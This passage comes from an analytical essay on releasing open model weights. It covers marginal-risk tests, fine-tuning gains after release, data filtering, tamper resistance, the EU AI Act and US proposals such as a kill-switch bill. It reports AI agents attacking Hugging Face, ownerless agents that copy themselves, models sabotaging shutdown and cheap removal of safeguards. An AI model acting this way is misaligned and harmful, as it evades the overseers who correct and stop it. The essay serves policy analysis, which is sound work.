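| Wait, even chance of discovery, rival release likely | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40.5 |
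| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | Any | 35.5 |

Waiting is better here whenever d × s is more than 0.19. So besides permanence, the argument requires that the developer can learn something by waiting and that its restraint affects what other people can download. Most of the replies dispute one of these two numbers or claim that the loss from waiting is far greater than 10.

### How the argument developed

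As a precaution, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version more than two months before OpenAI did.

In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative to publishing models. A developer would let people use a model, normally through a cloud service, without giving them the model itself. Shevlane set two conditions. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reconstructing the model. The first firm's mailbox agent uses Claude in this way. Meta can't meet the second condition with Llama once people have downloaded it, because they can modify their copies whatever the licence prohibits.

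Seger, Dreksler and colleagues turned this into a rule about release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They expected that some of these models could become safe to publish once society was better prepared, so their argument supports delay without requiring permanent secrecy. They also looked for other ways to achieve what people want from openness, such as giving outside researchers deeper access.

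The argument appeared in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which proposed tiers of openness. The paper said that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It pointed out that one company can freely publish, with very little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

By 2026, it was no longer controversial that releasing weights is irreversible. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues state this outright and conclude that developers shouldn't publish weights without assessing the risks, including risks that appear only after someone has modified the model. They also explain that this assessment is hard because the developer has to predict the harm before release, when it has the least evidence.

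### Gains that come after release

Testing before release measures what a model can do with the methods people know at the time. In September 2024, Alibaba published a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which solved 8 of the 30 problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest.

A few months later, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a cheap way to improve the model. The researchers trained it to imitate 1,000 worked solutions that included the reasoning, and made it continue reasoning when it would have stopped early. The improved model solved 17 of the 30 problems. This training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $21 at the rental price assumed earlier. Preparing the examples cost more, but the researchers published those too.

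DeepSeek had already done better in January 2025, when it trained another version of the same Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own R1 model. The resulting model averaged 73% on the contest. Alibaba couldn't have measured this ability in September 2024 by testing the model as it was then.

The pattern is older than reasoning models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways to improve models after initial training. Most of the methods helped as much as training with five times more computing power would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

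People can also find better ways to use a hosted model, but its provider can test it again and respond. A developer can't respond in the same way after releasing a model's weights, so it might sensibly offer any model that scores close to a danger threshold only as a hosted service.

Later improvements to a released model matter less if better models are available by then. In early 2025, anyone who wanted an open-weight model for hard reasoning and had enough hardware could use R1 itself instead of an improved Qwen. An old model is most worth improving if it has something that newer ones lack. It might fit on a gaming graphics card, for instance, or date from before its developer began filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

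### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists the inability to withdraw access among five distinctive properties of open models. But a permanent release adds no harm if people could already do the same things with other tools, so the paper proposes measuring marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and other technology already make possible.

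Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. They judged that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low at the time, but that image generators had made it considerably easier to produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

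The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used similar reasoning in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions at the time but didn't rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

The test is useful when applied to agents that no provider can shut off. Such agents are already possible, so another model with the abilities and hardware needs of Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little risk. A model with the same abilities that ran on a gaming graphics card would add much more, because far more people could run it. An assessment based only on benchmark scores would rate the two releases the same.

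Judging releases by their marginal risk has a weakness when they follow one another quickly, because each one raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a substantial one even if each seems acceptable. If every release raised the risk by 5%, the risk would double after about 15 releases, even though no single developer had added much to it. Moonshot aims to avoid advancing the most dangerous abilities available anywhere with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this aim is vulnerable to the same problem.

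The low estimate for finding software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, but by late 2026 GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. The NTIA's plan lets the government respond to such a change by restricting later models, but it would be too late to restrict the model that revealed the change.

This doesn't make the test wrong. Without a comparison, people could object to any release by describing a possible misuse. But an estimate of low marginal risk applies to a certain date, and the developer uses it to make a decision that lasts indefinitely.

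### When others release anyway

If another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, a company that withholds its weights disadvantages its users and protects almost nobody. In the example above, s is close to zero.

Events in 2026 give this reply a good deal of support. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities. Five months later, an American developer judged a Chinese open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete software exploits, according to a November report by two Republican committee chairs, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The model came from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and anyone could download it. Holding back one model had delayed public access to this ability by about five months.

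A five-month delay can still help if defenders use it. A software company with early access to a model can find and fix many of the worst flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool. The delay helps much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

It is also uncertain how long others will keep publishing weights. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The committee chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to these models. Only a few companies can currently train the largest open-weight models, so decisions by two or three of them could change the supply considerably.

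The reply that an equivalent model will be available anyway also weakens the case for releasing, because a second such model would add less benefit as well as less harm. A developer can't consistently claim both that its model will transform research and that withholding it would make no difference.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's participation. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because China would also benefit from preventing them.

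### The value of a model nobody can withdraw

The property that makes releasing a model's weights dangerous can also be the reason someone needs the model, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to analyse the log of the attack. According to the company, they first tried leading hosted models. The work involved sending the models many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

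The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when it would normally have taken days. Neither the attackers' data nor the credentials mentioned in it left Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, which is fair because those safeguards also block attackers.

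Better access to hosted models might also have solved the problem. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, a hosted model might have analysed the log. But it would then have been relying on the company whose agents had attacked it, before either company knew this. Hugging Face needed no outside company's permission to use GLM-5.2, and an order like the one that withdrew Fable in June couldn't have interrupted the work.

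A defender needs a copy it controls, but that copy doesn't have to be public. A developer could give hospitals, banks and security companies private copies to run on their own machines. But every copy would add to the risk of theft, and the developer would decide who counted as a defender. A small company that nobody had thought to approve would be left out, although it could download GLM-5.2 today if it had the hardware.

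Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues more broadly for releasing weights. Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed the open letter in July. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. It adds that open weights would let customers keep what they had built if a provider raised its prices or closed.

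This last point challenges the assumption that waiting keeps every option open. If restrictions left a few companies in control of advanced AI for several years, their competitors might disappear and their customers might become too dependent to leave. Publishing weights later might not undo that. The harm from waiting could then be much greater than the 10 in the example, and part of it could be permanent.

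Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but not about defence. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes send a fix to all its users within days. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence for open weights in cybersecurity but is almost irrelevant to biology.

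A commercial dispute lies behind the safety argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, where the largest companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The signatories have interests too, since many of them sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a good reason for independent organisations to do the testing.

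### What a developer can do before release

Most proposals combine several precautions, because each covers a different kind of mistake.

With staged access, the developer offers the model to auditors first, then to more users through a hosted service, and publishes the weights last. The hosted stage reveals how people misuse the model while the developer can still cut them off. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing it. Twelve days is long enough to find common failures, but Anthropic's investigations suggest that some abuse takes weeks to detect. Hosted users also can't modify the weights, so this stage provides little evidence about modified versions.

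A developer can study the worst-case risks of releasing a model by modifying the model itself. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version did worse than OpenAI's hosted o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk in these fields. Its biological ability was at most slightly greater than that of other open-weight models, and the researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss-120b wouldn't substantially advance what was already available.

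This is much better evidence than a test of the original model, which might refuse dangerous requests. But it covers only the methods OpenAI tried in 2025, and developers need to repeat the test for each new model. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken safety training when they adapt a model, so developers should test ordinary modifications too.

Data filtering removes dangerous material before training so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities,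 and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a search tool could supply such information. This weakness particularly matters for an agent with a browser, which can look up some of what its developer removed.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for specialised facts than for general skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after filtering, probably because a model can develop that skill by writing ordinary software, but a model can't learn a rare laboratory procedure that way.

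In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates later attempts to make unwanted changes to the model and trains the weights to make such changes difficult. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that small changes in how they ran the tests could make the apparent protection disappear. A developer that tests its defence against a narrow range of attacks can easily become overconfident.

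Newer methods are meant to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used such a method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as when it had been removed by a common method applied after training. Amodei calls related work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising. Nobody has yet shown that such a method would keep dangerous knowledge out of a model as large as Kimi K3 for years.

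The committee chairs write that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's published model with a few thousand dollars of computing. That cost would deter a casual user but not a criminal group, and anyone who did so could then share the modified weights with everyone else.

These precautions change only what a copy can do, and they don't give the developer a way to stop one that is running. They are also poorly suited to keeping agents from surviving without an owner, because the necessary skills are ordinary, as Palisade's copying tests showed. A developer could remove knowledge of viruses and still sell a useful office assistant, but it couldn't remove system administration from a programming model without ruining the model's usefulness.

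### What the European law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of the technical documentation it otherwise requires, unless the models are powerful. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

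The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

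A capable open model can fall below the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K2 required roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the threshold.

Later improvements can also fall outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The 26 minutes of training that doubled Qwen2.5's score used far less than that.

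The Act's preamble calls for early notice of models that may pose systemic risk, especially if the developer plans to publish them, because compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release. The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, the developer could do little more than delete the download page.

The EU's voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release and emphasizes earlier safeguards, documentation and warnings to users.

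The Act has no separate rules for autonomous agents, but it addresses the models that could run them. Its preamble lists self-copying models and problems of human control among possible systemic risks, and its criteria for designating a model include autonomy and access to tools. The code of practice also requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control. This is the most direct treatment of the subject in any law discussed here, but it applies to the developer before and around the release and doesn't make anyone responsible for finding an agent that has lost its operator.

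### American proposals

The United States has no comparable law on open weights. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

The November report by the committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, is mainly about dependence on China. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an investigation into where Chinese models come from, how developers trained them and how American companies acquire them. Garbarino and Moolenaar compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. They expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product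 without disclosing its origin.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies in the investigation used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open-weight alternatives. This would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but American developers would be no more able to shut off agents running on their open weights.

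The chairs discuss autonomous attacks but don't treat agents without owners as a separate problem. Their foreword cites breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If the model ran on the attacker's own machines, no provider could have interrupted it. The recommendations under "Know What Is Running" would at least address the lack of records that makes a forgotten agent hard to find.

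Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models in a July 2026 statement. Amodei calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. But he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models pose more risk than closed ones.

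That proposal fits the irreversibility argument well if testing happens before the weights are public and a failed test can stop the release. The statement mentions that weights can't be withdrawn and that models may have alignment problems. Neither the statement nor the industry letter it responds to discusses autonomous agents or who should stop one after release.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, citing the attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report certain events, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, unless they happened during structured testing.

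A provider such as Anthropic could meet the shutdown requirement for its hosted models, as it showed in June, but a developer of open weights could meet it only for the copies on its own machines. Congress would in effect prohibit large developers from publishing their most powerful models if it applied the requirement to every copy. If the requirement applied only to copies the developer controls, the law would not cover the second firm's agent.
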